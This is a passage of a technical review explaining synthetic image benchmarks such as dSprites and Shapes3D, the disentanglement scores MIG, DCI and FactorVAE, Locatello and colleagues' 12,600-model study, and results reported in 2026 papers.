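# Synthetic benchmark datasets in interpretability and distribution-shift research

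## How a synthetic benchmark is built and what its labels provide

A synthetic benchmark is a dataset produced by a program, or in a few cases by a machine in a closed box, so that researchers know the causes of every example in it. Most of the well-known ones consist of small images with records of the properties that produced them. For example, an image of a white heart on a black background comes with the heart's size, angle and position. Machine learning researchers use these datasets to compare methods whose results are otherwise hard to check. Some methods break images down into the properties that produced them, some explain why a trained model gave a particular answer, and others are meant to detect when a model's incoming data stop resembling its training data.

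A factor of variation, or factor, is a property that the maker of the data varies on purpose. The recorded values of the factors are the ground truth, the correct answers that researchers compare with a method's output.

Collected photographs usually come without a record of properties such as the direction of the light. To check a method that is supposed to find that direction in a large set of portraits, researchers need the true direction for each one. Even when it is recorded, it may be correlated with other properties of the portraits. If most of the side-lit portraits are also close-ups, a number that actually tracks the camera's distance will appear to track the light.

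In *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal and colleagues (2019) explain why the field depends on synthetic images. Real recordings are expensive and often lack ground truth because of confounding, while synthetic images are cheap and their factors are easy to control. They write that CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, permits only qualitative evaluation, which in practice means looking at the results and judging whether they seem right. Researchers who rely on synthetic images are assuming that methods that work on simple shapes, such as hearts and squares, will also work on other data.

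### Building dSprites

For measuring how well a method finds the factors, the most common dataset in 2019 was dSprites, according to Gondal and colleagues. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, started from three outlines: a square, an ellipse and a heart. A program draws each outline at 6 sizes, in even steps from half size to full size, which makes 18 pictures. It turns each of those to 40 angles around the circle, for 720 pictures, and then puts every one of the 720 at 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions:

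3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280

Each image measures 64 × 64 pixels, and each pixel is either black or white. Every combination of factor values occurs exactly once. The dataset's description lists colour as a sixth factor, but its only value is white, so papers that use the data usually list five.

The images are stored in a fixed order, with vertical position changing fastest, so each image's labels can be worked out from its place in the file. Moving one place along the file shifts the shape one step vertically, moving 32 places shifts it one step horizontally, moving 1,024 places rotates it by one step, and moving 245,760 places replaces it with a different shape. The catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists the download size as 26.73 MiB, which is small enough to use on a laptop.

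The labels are exact because they are the numbers used to draw the images, not an annotator's guesses. The factors are also independent of each other because every combination occurs once. Knowing that an image shows a heart therefore doesn't help predict the heart's size or position. In photographs, such factors are almost never independent.

Most usefully, a researcher can change one factor while keeping the others fixed. To test whether a value inside a model depends on the angle, the researcher can run the model on the 40 images of one heart at one size and position, with one image for each angle. If the value changes, the angle caused the change, because the images differ in no other way.

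### What the methods look for

A dSprites image is a list of 4,096 pixel values, but five numbers are enough to describe what it shows. Many models start by turning an input into a shorter list of numbers, called its *representation*. Each number in that list is a *latent variable*, or latent. The model learns what each latent stores during training, and the latents are not labeled. *Disentanglement* means that each latent tracks only one factor. Ideally, a model trained on dSprites would have one latent that tracks horizontal position, another that tracks size, and so on.

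Disentanglement requires more than completeness. Suppose one latent holds the sum of a shape's horizontal and vertical positions and another holds their difference. Together they determine the position exactly, but increasing the first alone moves the shape diagonally. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the practical harm with a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one latent mixes the positions of the two objects, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife. Measuring disentanglement is a separate problem, with several competing scores.

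The usual tool for learning such representations without labels is the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks. The first network, the encoder, turns an image x into a mean μ and a spread σ for each latent. The model then draws a random value for each latent from the bell curve with that mean and spread. The second network, the decoder, has to redraw the image from these values, z, alone. Training lowers a loss with two parts, which Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li (2026), in *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching*, give in a form equivalent to this:

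loss = −E[log p(x | z)] + β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first part is the reconstruction error, which is large when the decoder assigns a low probability to the original pixels. The second part is a penalty for how far the encoder's bell curves for this image, q(z | x), differ from a reference p(z), normally a separate bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1 for each latent. For one latent, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A latent with those settings for every image gives the decoder no information about the image. A latent that carries precise information, for example with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, adds about 2.3 to the penalty.

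The weight β sets the relative importance of the two parts. With β = 1 the model is an ordinary VAE. With a larger β it is a β-VAE, in which a latent must improve the reconstruction more to stay in use. The reference treats the latents as independent, so the hope is that using a large β to pull the representation towards it will separate the latents too. But the formula does not refer to factors, and a factor that changes few pixels has little effect on the reconstruction error, however important it is to a person looking at the picture.

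This loss is old by the field's standards but is still used as a component. Sumba and colleagues add it to a flow-matching model, a newer kind of image generator, and try six values of β between 1 and 16 on each of two benchmarks.

### An angle that the image does not show

dSprites has a label for everything that varies, and one of those labels is still partly unreadable. A square looks the same after a quarter turn. Squares at 10, 100, 190 and 280 degrees make the same picture, and no person or program can tell from the picture which of the four labels belongs to it. An ellipse looks the same after half a turn, so its angles come in indistinguishable pairs. Only the heart shows its angle in full.

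Forty equally frequent angles carry log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits of information. An image of a square leaves four possible angles, so two of those bits are missing. An image of an ellipse leaves two possible angles, so one bit is missing, and an image of the third shape loses none. The average loss across the three shapes is one bit, so even a perfect reader of the images recovers only about 81% of the information in the orientation label.

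A method that must predict the angle as a single number does worse still. For the square above, the guess with the smallest average squared error is 145 degrees, the mean of the four labels. That guess is 45 degrees from the nearest correct answer, the largest error possible for a square.

Matthey and colleagues write that they chose the steps so that all the images would differ, but a square looks the same after a quarter turn. Their statement may still be partly true. If the 40 angles run in even steps from 0 to 2π with both ends included, as their notation suggests, one step is about 9.2 degrees and a quarter turn is 9.75 steps, so no step lands exactly on a quarter turn. Ten steps miss it by only 2.3 degrees, however. For a square a third as wide as the frame, that moves the corners by roughly 0.6 of a pixel, which gives a model little to distinguish the two images. On the same reading,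 the first and last angles are identical, so even the hearts include exact duplicates.

Zheng and colleagues were still working around the defect in 2026. They restrict orientation to a quarter turn because over a full turn the angle "is not a function of the image". Their method starts from a representation that contains a linear mixture of the factors, and rotates it until each latent matches one factor. Without the restriction, no such representation exists for any method to start from.

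Even with the restriction, the best linear readout of the factors from the representation explained only about 53% of their variance on dSprites, against 86% on Shapes3D, a set of rendered three-dimensional scenes. Since the duplicates were already gone, something other than symmetry must have limited the readout on dSprites.

Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, kept the full circle of orientations. They trained a β-VAE on all of dSprites with seven values of β and picked the best model, which had high overall disentanglement scores. They then evaluated it on images in which only two factors varied. When those factors were size and orientation, the only active latent followed size, and none followed orientation.

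Gupta and colleagues also measured how well a linear model could predict the factors from the active latents, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two positions scored above 0.99, and size with shape scored 0.99. The pairs that included orientation scored much lower, at 0.51 with size and 0.63 with shape. Some of these subsets are tiny (18 images for size with shape), and they interpret only the overall pattern of the results.

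They suspect that the cause is the symmetry, which has a different period for each shape, but they say they have not tested this. One of at least two other possible causes is that angles form a circle, where 359 degrees is next to 0, while a single latent is a line with two ends. The β-VAE failed in a similar way on their own dataset, in which an object's hue runs round the full colour circle. It split hue between two latents, neither of which covered the whole circle. Symmetry cannot explain this failure, because no two hues in the dataset look the same.

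The reconstruction error may also cause a poor score for orientation, because a small rotation changes few pixels. On Shapes3D, Zheng and colleagues found that VAEs captured the colours of the floor, wall and object to some degree but lost size, shape and orientation almost entirely. They attributed this to the number of pixels each factor controls, though they had not tuned β in that comparison. So a poor result for orientation on dSprites may come from the images, the shape of the latent or the training loss, and a researcher cannot tell which from the score alone.

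Other datasets avoid the problem by design. Orientation in Shapes3D ranges only from −30 to 30 degrees, which is too narrow for a square-sided object to return to its starting appearance. In MPI3D, a robot arm holds the objects, and Gondal and colleagues made sure that an object's axes of symmetry never line up with the arm's joints, so every movement is visible.

### What the grid leaves out

Matthey and colleagues call dSprites a unit test, a programmer's term for a small check of one function in isolation. The term seems apt because each image contains one object and no noise, the factors vary independently, and every factor that affects the pixels is labelled. Gondal and colleagues point out that real cameras add colour fringes and real surfaces reflect light in complicated ways. Failing to find position or size in dSprites is therefore a serious problem for a method, but succeeding shows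 only that it works under conditions that no camera provides.

Some of the real-world complexity that synthetic images lack is easy to add. Gondal and colleagues describe three variants with the same factors. One gives the shape a random colour, another puts it on a noisy background, and the third places it over a random patch of Munch's painting *The Scream*, where the shape is visible only as a region of inverted colour. None of these variants adds a second object or a link between factors.

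A researcher can link factors by leaving images out, for example by dropping most of the large hearts. For some purposes, though, the grid has too few images. Gupta and colleagues wanted to train on images in which only two factors vary. dSprites provides 240 such images for size and orientation and 1,024 for the two positions, which is too few to train a model, and its factors take only the values on the grid. They therefore wrote a generator that draws each factor from a continuous range, and made 100,000 images with it.

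Zheng and colleagues also studied unbalanced data using images they rendered themselves. They trained on sets in which some factors were rare or pairs of factors varied together, and tested on balanced ones. Their rotation step still improved the recovery of single factors in every setting, but their renderer confined each factor to its own part of the picture or its own object.

### Related datasets

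Several other benchmarks are also full grids, with every combination present. Each Shapes3D scene contains one object, a floor and a wall (Burgess and Kim, 2018, *3D Shapes Dataset*). Cars3D consists of computer renderings of car models from different directions. For SmallNORB, an older benchmark, Huang and LeCun (2005, *THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0*) photographed 50 physical toys with two cameras under controlled light. MPI3D has three versions of the same scene, two simulated and one photographed. In the table, azimuth is the horizontal direction of view and elevation is the vertical direction.

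| Dataset | Factors, with number of values | Images | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape 3, size 6, orientation 40, horizontal position 32, vertical position 32 | 737,280 | Matthey and colleagues |
| Shapes3D | floor hue 10, wall hue 10, object hue 10, size 8, shape 4, orientation 15 | 480,000 | Burgess and Kim |
| Cars3D | car model 183, elevation 4, azimuth 24 | 17,568 | Sumba and colleagues |
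| SmallNORB | toy 50 (10 in each of 5 categories), lighting 6, elevation 9, azimuth 18 | 48,600 per camera | Huang and LeCun |
| MPI3D | object colour 6, object shape 6, object size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, two arm joints with 40 each | 1,036,800 per version | Gondal and colleagues |

Gondal and colleagues mention 199 car models for Cars3D, but 183 is the number that multiplies out to 17,568.

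A fixed grid gives everybody the same images, which makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't help researchers who need a factor it lacks. Lacoste, Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) found the range of factors in dSprites and Shapes3D too limited and published *Synbols*, a dataset generator. It draws written characters from 14 languages in more than 1,000 open-source fonts, and the user decides how each attribute varies. For example, two lines of code can fix every character at half size and scatter the characters so widely that some run off the edge of the image. Backgrounds can be colour gradients or natural photographs. A camouflage setting gives the character and background the same distribution of pixel colours, so that only texture distinguishes them. Each image comes with its attributes and a mask that marks which pixels belong to the character.

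### Kinds of distribution shift

Control over the factors also lets researchers create a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. In collected data, several kinds of shift often occur together. A hospital with a new scanner may also have new patients, so if a model's accuracy drops there, it is hard to tell which change caused it. With dSprites, a researcher can make one change at a time. For example, a classifier might be trained to predict the shape y in an image x.

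The mildest case is covariate shift, a change in the inputs. The classifier was trained on all sizes equally, but now most of the images are small. The input frequencies p(x) have changed, but the rule p(y | x) has not, because a small heart is still labeled a heart. The error rate rises if the classifier was already worse at small shapes.

Label frequencies can also change, which is called label shift. Suppose hearts make up a third of the training images but nine tenths of the test images. Each shape looks the same in both sets, so p(x | y) is unchanged and only p(y) differs. A classifier tuned to the training proportions will label too few of the ambiguous test images as hearts.

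Accuracy can fall much further when a correlation in the training data breaks at test time. Suppose the training set is the half of dSprites (368,640 images) in which hearts are on the left of the frame and squares and ellipses are on the right. A model trained to separate hearts from the other shapes can ignore shape and answer "heart" for anything on the left. This rule scores 100% on the training set but 0% on the other half of dSprites, where hearts are on the right and the other shapes are on the left. The link between position and label is a *spurious correlation*, meaning one that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere.

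Finally, the new data may contain values that never occurred in training. Lacoste and colleagues test this by sorting images by one factor, such as rotation. They test on the top fifth, use the bottom fifth for validation (tuning settings), and train on the rest. This is an extreme covariate shift, because p(x) in training is zero for every test image.

A milder version uses two factors, rotation and size. Every rotation and every size appears in training, but certain pairings do not, so the model is tested on new combinations of values it was trained on.

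## Scoring disentanglement: the study of 12,000 models

By 2019, researchers had several scores for comparing how well models disentangle. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) implemented six scores and six training methods and trained more than 12,000 models. A model's score depended more on its settings and random seed than on the training method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without using the labels.

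### What the scores measure

The Mutual Information Gap (MIG) uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H of a factor is the number of bits it takes to state the factor's value: log₂ 3, or 1.585, for three equally frequent shapes, and 5 for 32 equally frequent positions. The mutual information I between a latent and a factor is the number of those bits that a person learns, on average, by reading the latent. For each factor f, MIG compares the latent with the most information about it and the runner-up:

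MIG = (1/K) · Σₖ [ I(best latent; fₖ) − I(second-best latent; fₖ) ] / H(fₖ)

K is the number of factors. Suppose the best latent for shape carries 1.2 bits of information about it and the second best carries 0.4. The gap is 0.8 bits, which divided by shape's entropy of 1.585 bits gives 0.50. If the figures for horizontal position are 4.0 and 0.5 bits, the gap is 3.5 bits, which divided by an entropy of 5 bits gives 0.70. With only these two factors, the MIG is the mean of the two scores, 0.60.

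Latents are continuous, so a program has to sort their values into bins before it can count bits. Locatello and colleagues use 20 bins per latent and 10,000 images. The binning limits the score, because a latent with 20 possible values carries at most log₂ 20, or 4.32, bits, while each position coordinate in dSprites has 5. On dSprites, binning alone limits even a flawless model to about 0.90, and angles that can't be determined from the images lower the maximum further.

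MIG also doesn't penalize a latent for encoding more than one factor. If one latent has 18 well-separated values, one for each combination of shape and size, and no other latent contains information about either factor, both factors get the full score of 1.

DCI disentanglement detects this case because it starts from the latents. Eastwood and Williams proposed it in 2018 along with scores for completeness and informativeness, which account for the C and the I. For each factor, a program trains a predictor, usually a set of decision trees, to guess the factor from all the latents, then records how much each latent contributed. This gives each latent one importance value per factor. A latent scores 1 if it matters to only one factor and 0 if it matters equally to all of them. The score is 1 minus the entropy of how the latent's importance is spread across the factors, scaled so that an even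 spread has an entropy of 1. With five factors, a latent that matters equally to two and not at all to the other three scores 1 − log₅ 2, or 0.57. The final score is an average over the latents that gives little weight to useless ones.

DCI can miss when a model stores the same factor in more than one latent. If two latents each hold a full copy of an object's hue, DCI can still be perfect because each latent follows only one factor. The MIG for hue is zero, however, because the two latents are equally informative about it. A model can therefore have a high DCI and a low MIG without any measurement error.

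The FactorVAE score, which most of the papers from 2026 below report, works differently. A program picks a factor, holds it at one value in 64 images and lets everything else vary. It then looks for the latent that varies least across those images, relative to how much it usually varies, and guesses from that latent's index which factor was constant. The score is the share of correct guesses. Duplicate latents cost nothing here either, and a latent may leak some information about other factors as long as it still varies least. (FactorVAE is also the name of a training method, by the same researchers.)

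The scores agree moderately. On dSprites and its variants with random colours and with *The Scream*, Locatello and colleagues found that all the scores except Modularity ranked models in strongly correlated ways. On the other datasets the correlations were mild. MIG and DCI ranked models particularly alike. The longer journal version, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, covers over 14,000 models and puts more emphasis on the disagreement. It reports that the scores differ systematically, partly in what they count as disentangled and partly in how they estimate the link between latents and factors.

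### Why images alone cannot identify the factors

All six methods learn from images without labels, and Locatello and colleagues proved that no such method can disentangle factors in general. For two or more independent factors with a joint density p(f) = p(f₁) · p(f₂) · … · p(f_d), there are infinitely many invertible maps T from the set of possible factor values to itself for which T(f) has exactly the same distribution as f. Under each of these maps, every transformed factor depends on every original factor (∂Tᵢ/∂fⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j).

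Two Gaussian factors are enough to show why this matters. Let f₁ be a shape's horizontal position and f₂ its size, each measured from its average and each following a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1, independently of the other. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

r₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and r₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

The new numbers r₁ and r₂ both have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian numbers with zero covariance are independent. So the pair (r₁, r₂) has the same distribution as (f₁, f₂). This also follows from the joint density, which is proportional to exp(−(f₁² + f₂²)/2) and so depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change.

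Two programs can produce the same distribution of images from different factors. The first draws f₁ and f₂ at random and renders a shape with horizontal position f₁ and size f₂. The second draws r₁ and r₂, converts them with f₁ = (r₁ + r₂)/√2 and f₂ = (r₂ − r₁)/√2, and renders the shape in the same way. In the second program, raising r₁ by 1 moves the shape 0.71 units to the right and shrinks it by 0.71 units. A model whose latents match f₁ and f₂ is therefore perfectly disentangled if the first program made the data and completely entangled if the second did, and no number of images can show which program was used.

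Gaussians are convenient because rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged, while it changes other distributions. For example, rotating a uniform distribution on a square by 45 degrees moves its corners outside the original square. To handle other distributions, the proof uses each factor's cumulative distribution to convert it into a uniform number, then converts that into a Gaussian one. It rotates the Gaussians with a matrix that has no zero entries and then reverses the conversions. The resulting variables have the original distribution, and each depends on all the factors.

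Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover dSprites, whose factors take only discrete values and so have no probability density. But dSprites has the same problem, because any reshuffling of its 737,280 factor combinations leaves them all equally frequent. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already shown the basic problem in 1999, with a similar result for nonlinear independent component analysis, the older field that tries to recover mixed signals. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this and present the complete entanglement of the alternative factors as their main addition.

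The ambiguity also appears in trained models. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, called latents, and is trained so that the list follows a standard bell curve in every direction. Ordinary training doesn't favour any rotation of that list. In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) trained such flows on small portraits from CelebA, each with 2,352 colour values, and found no latents that reappeared when they changed the random seed. When they added a penalty that pushes the latents to change the image in directions at right angles to each other, about 121 latents reappeared between two runs.

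That result also illustrates a limit of the theorem, which concerns arbitrary ways of producing images. Real data may have structure that makes one set of factors stand out. A method may also have an inductive bias, a preference among solutions that fit equally well, and the preferred solution may happen to be the true one. In a short follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) write that such biases may be enough in practice. VAEs often come close to the true factors on these datasets, because their loss depends more on rotation than it appears to. But the bias has to suit the data, and nobody can check whether it does on a new dataset without labels.

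### 12,600 training runs

The six methods each change the VAE loss differently. β-VAE raises the weight of the existing penalty. AnnealedVAE starts with a tight limit on how much information the latents may carry and loosens it during training, in the hope that they will encode one factor at a time. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise *total correlation*, a measure of how dependent the latents are on one another across the whole dataset. The two versions of DIP-VAE push the latents towards zero covariance and equal variance.

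Locatello and colleagues trained six methods on seven datasets: dSprites, its three variants, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 models. This took the equivalent of about two and a half years of computing on a single graphics processor. They used the same network design, optimiser, batch size and number of latents (ten) throughout, so differences in score had to come from the method, the penalty strength or the seed.

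On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance in models' scores. The method and regularization strength together explained 59%. The other 41% came from the random seed, which was the only difference between models with identical settings.

On Cars3D, the ranges of FactorVAE scores for the six methods overlapped heavily, and a lucky run at a bad regularization strength often beat an unlucky run at a good one. Some methods reached higher maximum scores on particular datasets, but none was consistently ahead. This seriously weakens the claims of earlier papers that ran a few seeds and credited the difference in scores to a new loss. It doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, because the researchers fixed the six strengths in advance and concede that some methods might have done better with other values.

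Stronger penalties generally made the sampled values of the latent variables, which the decoder receives, less correlated with each other, as the methods' losses were designed to do. But researchers normally use the encoder's means as the representation, and the total correlation of the means generally increased with the strength of the penalty. DIP-VAE-I was the exception because its penalty applies to the means directly.

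### Choosing a model without labels

If seeds matter this much, a user could train many models and keep the best, but finding the best with MIG, DCI or the other scores requires the true factors. Someone with enough labels to compute these scores could use the labels for training instead. Locatello and colleagues therefore looked for ways to choose a model without labels for the dataset at hand.

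Locatello et al. first checked quantities that any user can compute, such as the reconstruction error, the size of the VAE's penalty and the total correlation. None was consistently related to the disentanglement scores. Fixed rules for choosing the regularization strength also failed, because the best strength varied from dataset to dataset.

The remaining idea was to find good settings on a dataset with labels, such as dSprites, and reuse them elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, the researchers drew a seed, a score and a dataset at random, took the method and strength that did best for that combination, and compared a model with those settings against a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of trials in which the model with the chosen settings did at least as well as the random one.

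| Where the chosen settings had to prove themselves | At least as good as a random model |
|---|---|
| Same dataset and same score, new seed | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, different score | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.3% |
| Different dataset and different score | 54.9% |

Blind guessing would succeed about half the time, or slightly more because ties count as successes. Even in the easiest case, with the labels of the very same dataset behind the choice, a random model won about one trial in five. Moving to another dataset took away most of the advantage, and changing the score as well took away nearly all of it. Good settings carried over reliably only between dSprites and its coloured variant, which are hardly different datasets. (Gondal and colleagues built MPI3D partly to see whether settings carry over from renderings to photographs.)

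When the dataset stays the same and only the score changes, the figure falls to 62.6%, which removes more than half of the advantage over guessing. Two scores can be correlated in how they rank models and still lead to different choices of settings.

### Do disentangled representations need fewer labels?

One promised benefit of disentanglement was that later tasks would need fewer labelled examples. If one latent encodes only size, a classifier should learn to read size from a few labelled images. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to recover the factors from each representation. They divided the accuracy after 100 labelled examples by the accuracy after 10,000 and called the ratio statistical efficiency. Models with higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably have higher ratios.

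The results for plain accuracy were more favorable to disentanglement. Accuracy rose with most of the disentanglement scores on the dSprites variants and to some extent on Shapes3D, but not on the other datasets. The researchers point out that the scores may partly reflect how much information a representation contains, in which case accuracy would rise even if separating the factors didn't help.

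Locatello and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the negative result. Their models mostly failed to disentangle the factors reliably, so the study provides little evidence about what a properly disentangled representation would do. The researchers didn't test interpretability or fairness, two other possible benefits. In the 2020 commentary, they cite later work that found disentanglement useful for fairness and abstract visual reasoning.

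The ratio is also an odd measure because it can favor a less accurate representation. A representation that gives 40% accuracy with 100 labels and 50% with 10,000 has a ratio of 0.80. One that gives 70% and 95% has a ratio of only 0.74, even though it is more accurate with either number of labels.

Results for newer models are partly different. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed the same ratio for their own method and for four that use diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise step by step. On Shapes3D, their method had the highest DCI (0.977) and kept 89.0% of its accuracy with 100 labels. DisDiff, the diffusion method with the lowest DCI (0.723), kept 73.2%.

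The pattern does not hold in the middle of the ranking. EncDiff had a higher DCI than DyGA (0.969 against 0.938) but kept a smaller share (77.2% against 86.3%). On MPI3D's simple rendering, EncDiff's DCI was about twice DisDiff's (0.685 against 0.337), but the two kept almost the same share (70.1% and 70.0%). This is weak evidence in either direction, because there are only five methods and they differ in many other ways.

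### Weak supervision: pairs that share a factor

The main response to the theorem is to stop learning from single, unrelated images and use weak supervision, which is information that falls short of labels, such as knowing that two images have some factor in common. Neighbouring video frames often do, because an object can move between frames while its size stays the same.

In the Gaussian example, suppose the images come in pairs with the same position f₁ and sizes that differ by Δ. In the original coordinates, position stays fixed and size changes by Δ. In the rotated coordinates, r₁ changes by −Δ/√2 and r₂ by Δ/√2, so neither stays fixed. The two descriptions give the same distribution of single images but different distributions of pairs. A method that requires one latent to stay constant within each pair can therefore reject the rotated solution without position labels.

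Pairs that always share position isolate only position. If brightness is added as a third factor, size and brightness could still be rotated into each other, since both change in every pair. To separate every factor from the rest, different pairs have to share different factors. Even then, a latent may hold a rescaled or flipped version of its factor, which is harmless.

The published evidence for this reply includes proofs. Locatello and colleagues already cited results in nonlinear independent component analysis showing that the sources can be recovered from data with a time structure. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) summarize the work since then in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*. They list several kinds of extra information that make the factors identifiable under suitable assumptions: time or domain labels, data from interventions, and pairs that show the same scene with something changed.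 The 12,600 models are not evidence against these results, because none of them had such information.

Zheng and colleagues object on practical grounds that users can rarely verify the assumptions behind these proofs, and that most of the guarantees fail when the assumptions are even slightly wrong. For example, someone who pairs video frames assumes that some factor stayed constant between them, but if the camera was also drifting, perhaps none did.

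Their own proposal doesn't need pairs. It uses the pattern of which factors affect which parts of the data. Suppose f₁ affects only the left half of an image and f₂ only the right half, so there are two links between factors and halves. After a 45-degree rotation, r₁ and r₂ each affect both halves, so there are four. Penalizing the number of links therefore favors the original factors. The proof requires enough variety in the pattern. In their simulations, the method recovered the factors well when the data had that variety and poorly when every factor affected everything. Users don't know the pattern in a real dataset in advance, so they have to assume it is varied enough, though this is a milder assumption.

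### The benchmarks in 2026

Researchers still use the same datasets, mostly with newer kinds of generator. The table shows DCI disentanglement, with standard deviations, for methods from four 2026 papers. Chi and colleagues use flow matching and penalise overlap between the parts of the flow that belong to different latents. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) modify EncDiff so that the image generator has fewer ways to bypass the latents. Zheng and colleagues add their link penalty to EncDiff and other methods. Sumba and colleagues combine a VAE loss with flow matching.

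| Paper | Shapes3D | Cars3D | MPI3D | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | 0.977 ± 0.032 | 0.487 ± 0.034 | 0.710 ± 0.022 | not stated |
| Rasal and colleagues, 20 latents | 0.954 ± 0.030 | 0.624 ± 0.071 | 0.690 ± 0.031 | 10 |
| Zheng and colleagues, *Diverse Dictionary Learning* | 0.947 ± 0.005 | 0.256 ± 0.011 | 0.667 ± 0.047 | 3 |
| Sumba and colleagues, with β-TCVAE loss | 0.828 ± 0.054 | 0.357 ± 0.078 | none | 10, over several β |

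For comparison, Chi and colleagues list β-TCVAE, one of the six methods from 2019, at 0.613 on Shapes3D and 0.140 on Cars3D. Methods have clearly improved since then, and Shapes3D is now almost too easy to be a useful test, with several methods reaching a FactorVAE score of 1.000. Cars3D still leaves plenty of room for improvement on DCI, where Chi and colleagues get 0.487, even though the same models get a FactorVAE score of 0.980.

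The choice of scores favours the newer methods. In their main comparisons on these datasets, three of the four papers report only the FactorVAE score and DCI, neither of which penalises duplicate latents. Rasal and colleagues also report MIG, which does. In their ten-seed comparison on Shapes3D with ten latents, the full method reached 0.926 on DCI but only 0.353 on MIG. Shapes3D has six factors, so four latents are spare, and the most likely explanation for the gap is that several latents hold parts of the same factor. Chi and colleagues report a result consistent with this in an appendix, where going from 10 to 30 latents on MPI3D raised DCI disentanglement from 0.649 to 0.757 but lowered completeness, a score that drops when a factor is spread over several latents, from 0.609 to 0.573.

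Comparing scores across papers is risky even when the dataset and metric are the same. For FactorVAE, an older method, Galperin and Köthe report a DCI of 0.14 on Shapes3D, Zheng and colleagues report 0.48, and Chi and colleagues report 0.61. Differences in network design and training time probably explain much of this. But the range is wider than the gap between most competing methods, so only comparisons that one team ran under matched conditions mean much. Scores copied from another paper may also not match their source. Sumba and colleagues credit their baseline scores to Chi and colleagues and list 0.307 for DyGA on Cars3D, but Chi and colleagues' paper now lists 0.414, perhaps because it was revised.

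Seed reporting has improved but still falls short of the 2019 study, which used 50 seeds per setting. Rasal and colleagues do it best, running their method and the baseline with ten seeds each and the same training budget. They also include unfavourable results, such as a DCI of 0.602 with ten latents on MPI3D, below the baseline's 0.627.

One entry from Zheng and colleagues shows why three seeds are too few. For FactorVAE with a simpler penalty on Cars3D, they report a FactorVAE score of 0.501 ± 0.434. Two runs at about 0.75 and one at 0 would give those figures. If so, a single failed run makes the penalty look harmful. The ten models of Sumba and colleagues differ in β, so the spread in their results reflects both β and chance. Their example images come from the best run.

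Model selection has progressed less. Chi and colleagues do choose the strength of their penalty by criteria that need no factor labels, as recommended in the 2019 study. Galperin and Köthe tuned their VAE baselines on the portraits by how many latents reappear under a new seed, which also needs no labels. But reproducibility is a doubtful proxy for disentanglement. Of two settings of their penalty, the stronger gave about five times as many reproducible latents on the portraits but had the lower MIG on dSprites, 0.14 against 0.26. On Shapes3D, the stronger setting had the higher DCI score.

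None of this helps a user who has trained several models on unlabelled images and must choose one. Rasal and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on Shapes3D with 25 seeds. The runs reached similar reconstruction quality but fell into two groups with clearly different disentanglement, and the researchers needed the labels to tell which group was better. Their method makes bad runs rarer. They write that a robust label-free score would help with tuning it on new data.

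## Why small changes to the images break disentanglement

No method can disentangle every dataset without labels, yet VAEs do much better on dSprites and Shapes3D than a random arrangement of latents would. Their success depends on a shortcut in the encoder and a convenient property of the images. Adding a faint pattern to every image removed that property and lowered the VAEs' scores, in the clearest case almost to the level of a model with no preferred axes.

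### Where the preferred axes come from

Rotating a VAE's latents by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example with position and size, doesn't change the loss if the encoder's bell curves rotate too and the decoder first undoes the rotation. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) pointed out this invariance for the β-VAE, and *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) gave a proof.

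Trained VAEs often keep the factors separate, even though by that argument they should mix them arbitrarily. Rolínek and colleagues traced the reason to the encoder's noise. In practice the encoder gives each latent its own spread and no correlation with the others, so the noise can be wide along one latent and narrow along another, but it can't stretch diagonally. With ten latents, describing this noise takes 10 numbers per image, while a general bell curve would need 55. Rolínek and colleagues assume that researchers chose the simpler form mainly for convenience, hence the "by Accident" in their title.

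To see how this affects the axes, start near one image, where the decoder is roughly linear. Raising latent j by a small amount changes the pixels in proportion to a fixed list of numbers, cⱼ. Independent noise with spreads σ₁, σ₂ and so on then adds this much squared error to the reconstruction, on average:

extra error = σ₁²·|c₁|² + σ₂²·|c₂|² + …

Smaller spreads would reduce the error but raise the penalty. For latents in active use, the part of the penalty that depends on the spreads is roughly −ln(σ₁·σ₂·…). Holding the penalty constant therefore holds the product of the spreads constant, so the encoder can make one latent more precise only by making another less precise. With two latents, the error is smallest when σ₁|c₁| = σ₂|c₂|, where it equals 2·σ₁σ₂·|c₁|·|c₂|. Since σ₁σ₂ is constant, this minimum depends only on |c₁|·|c₂|.

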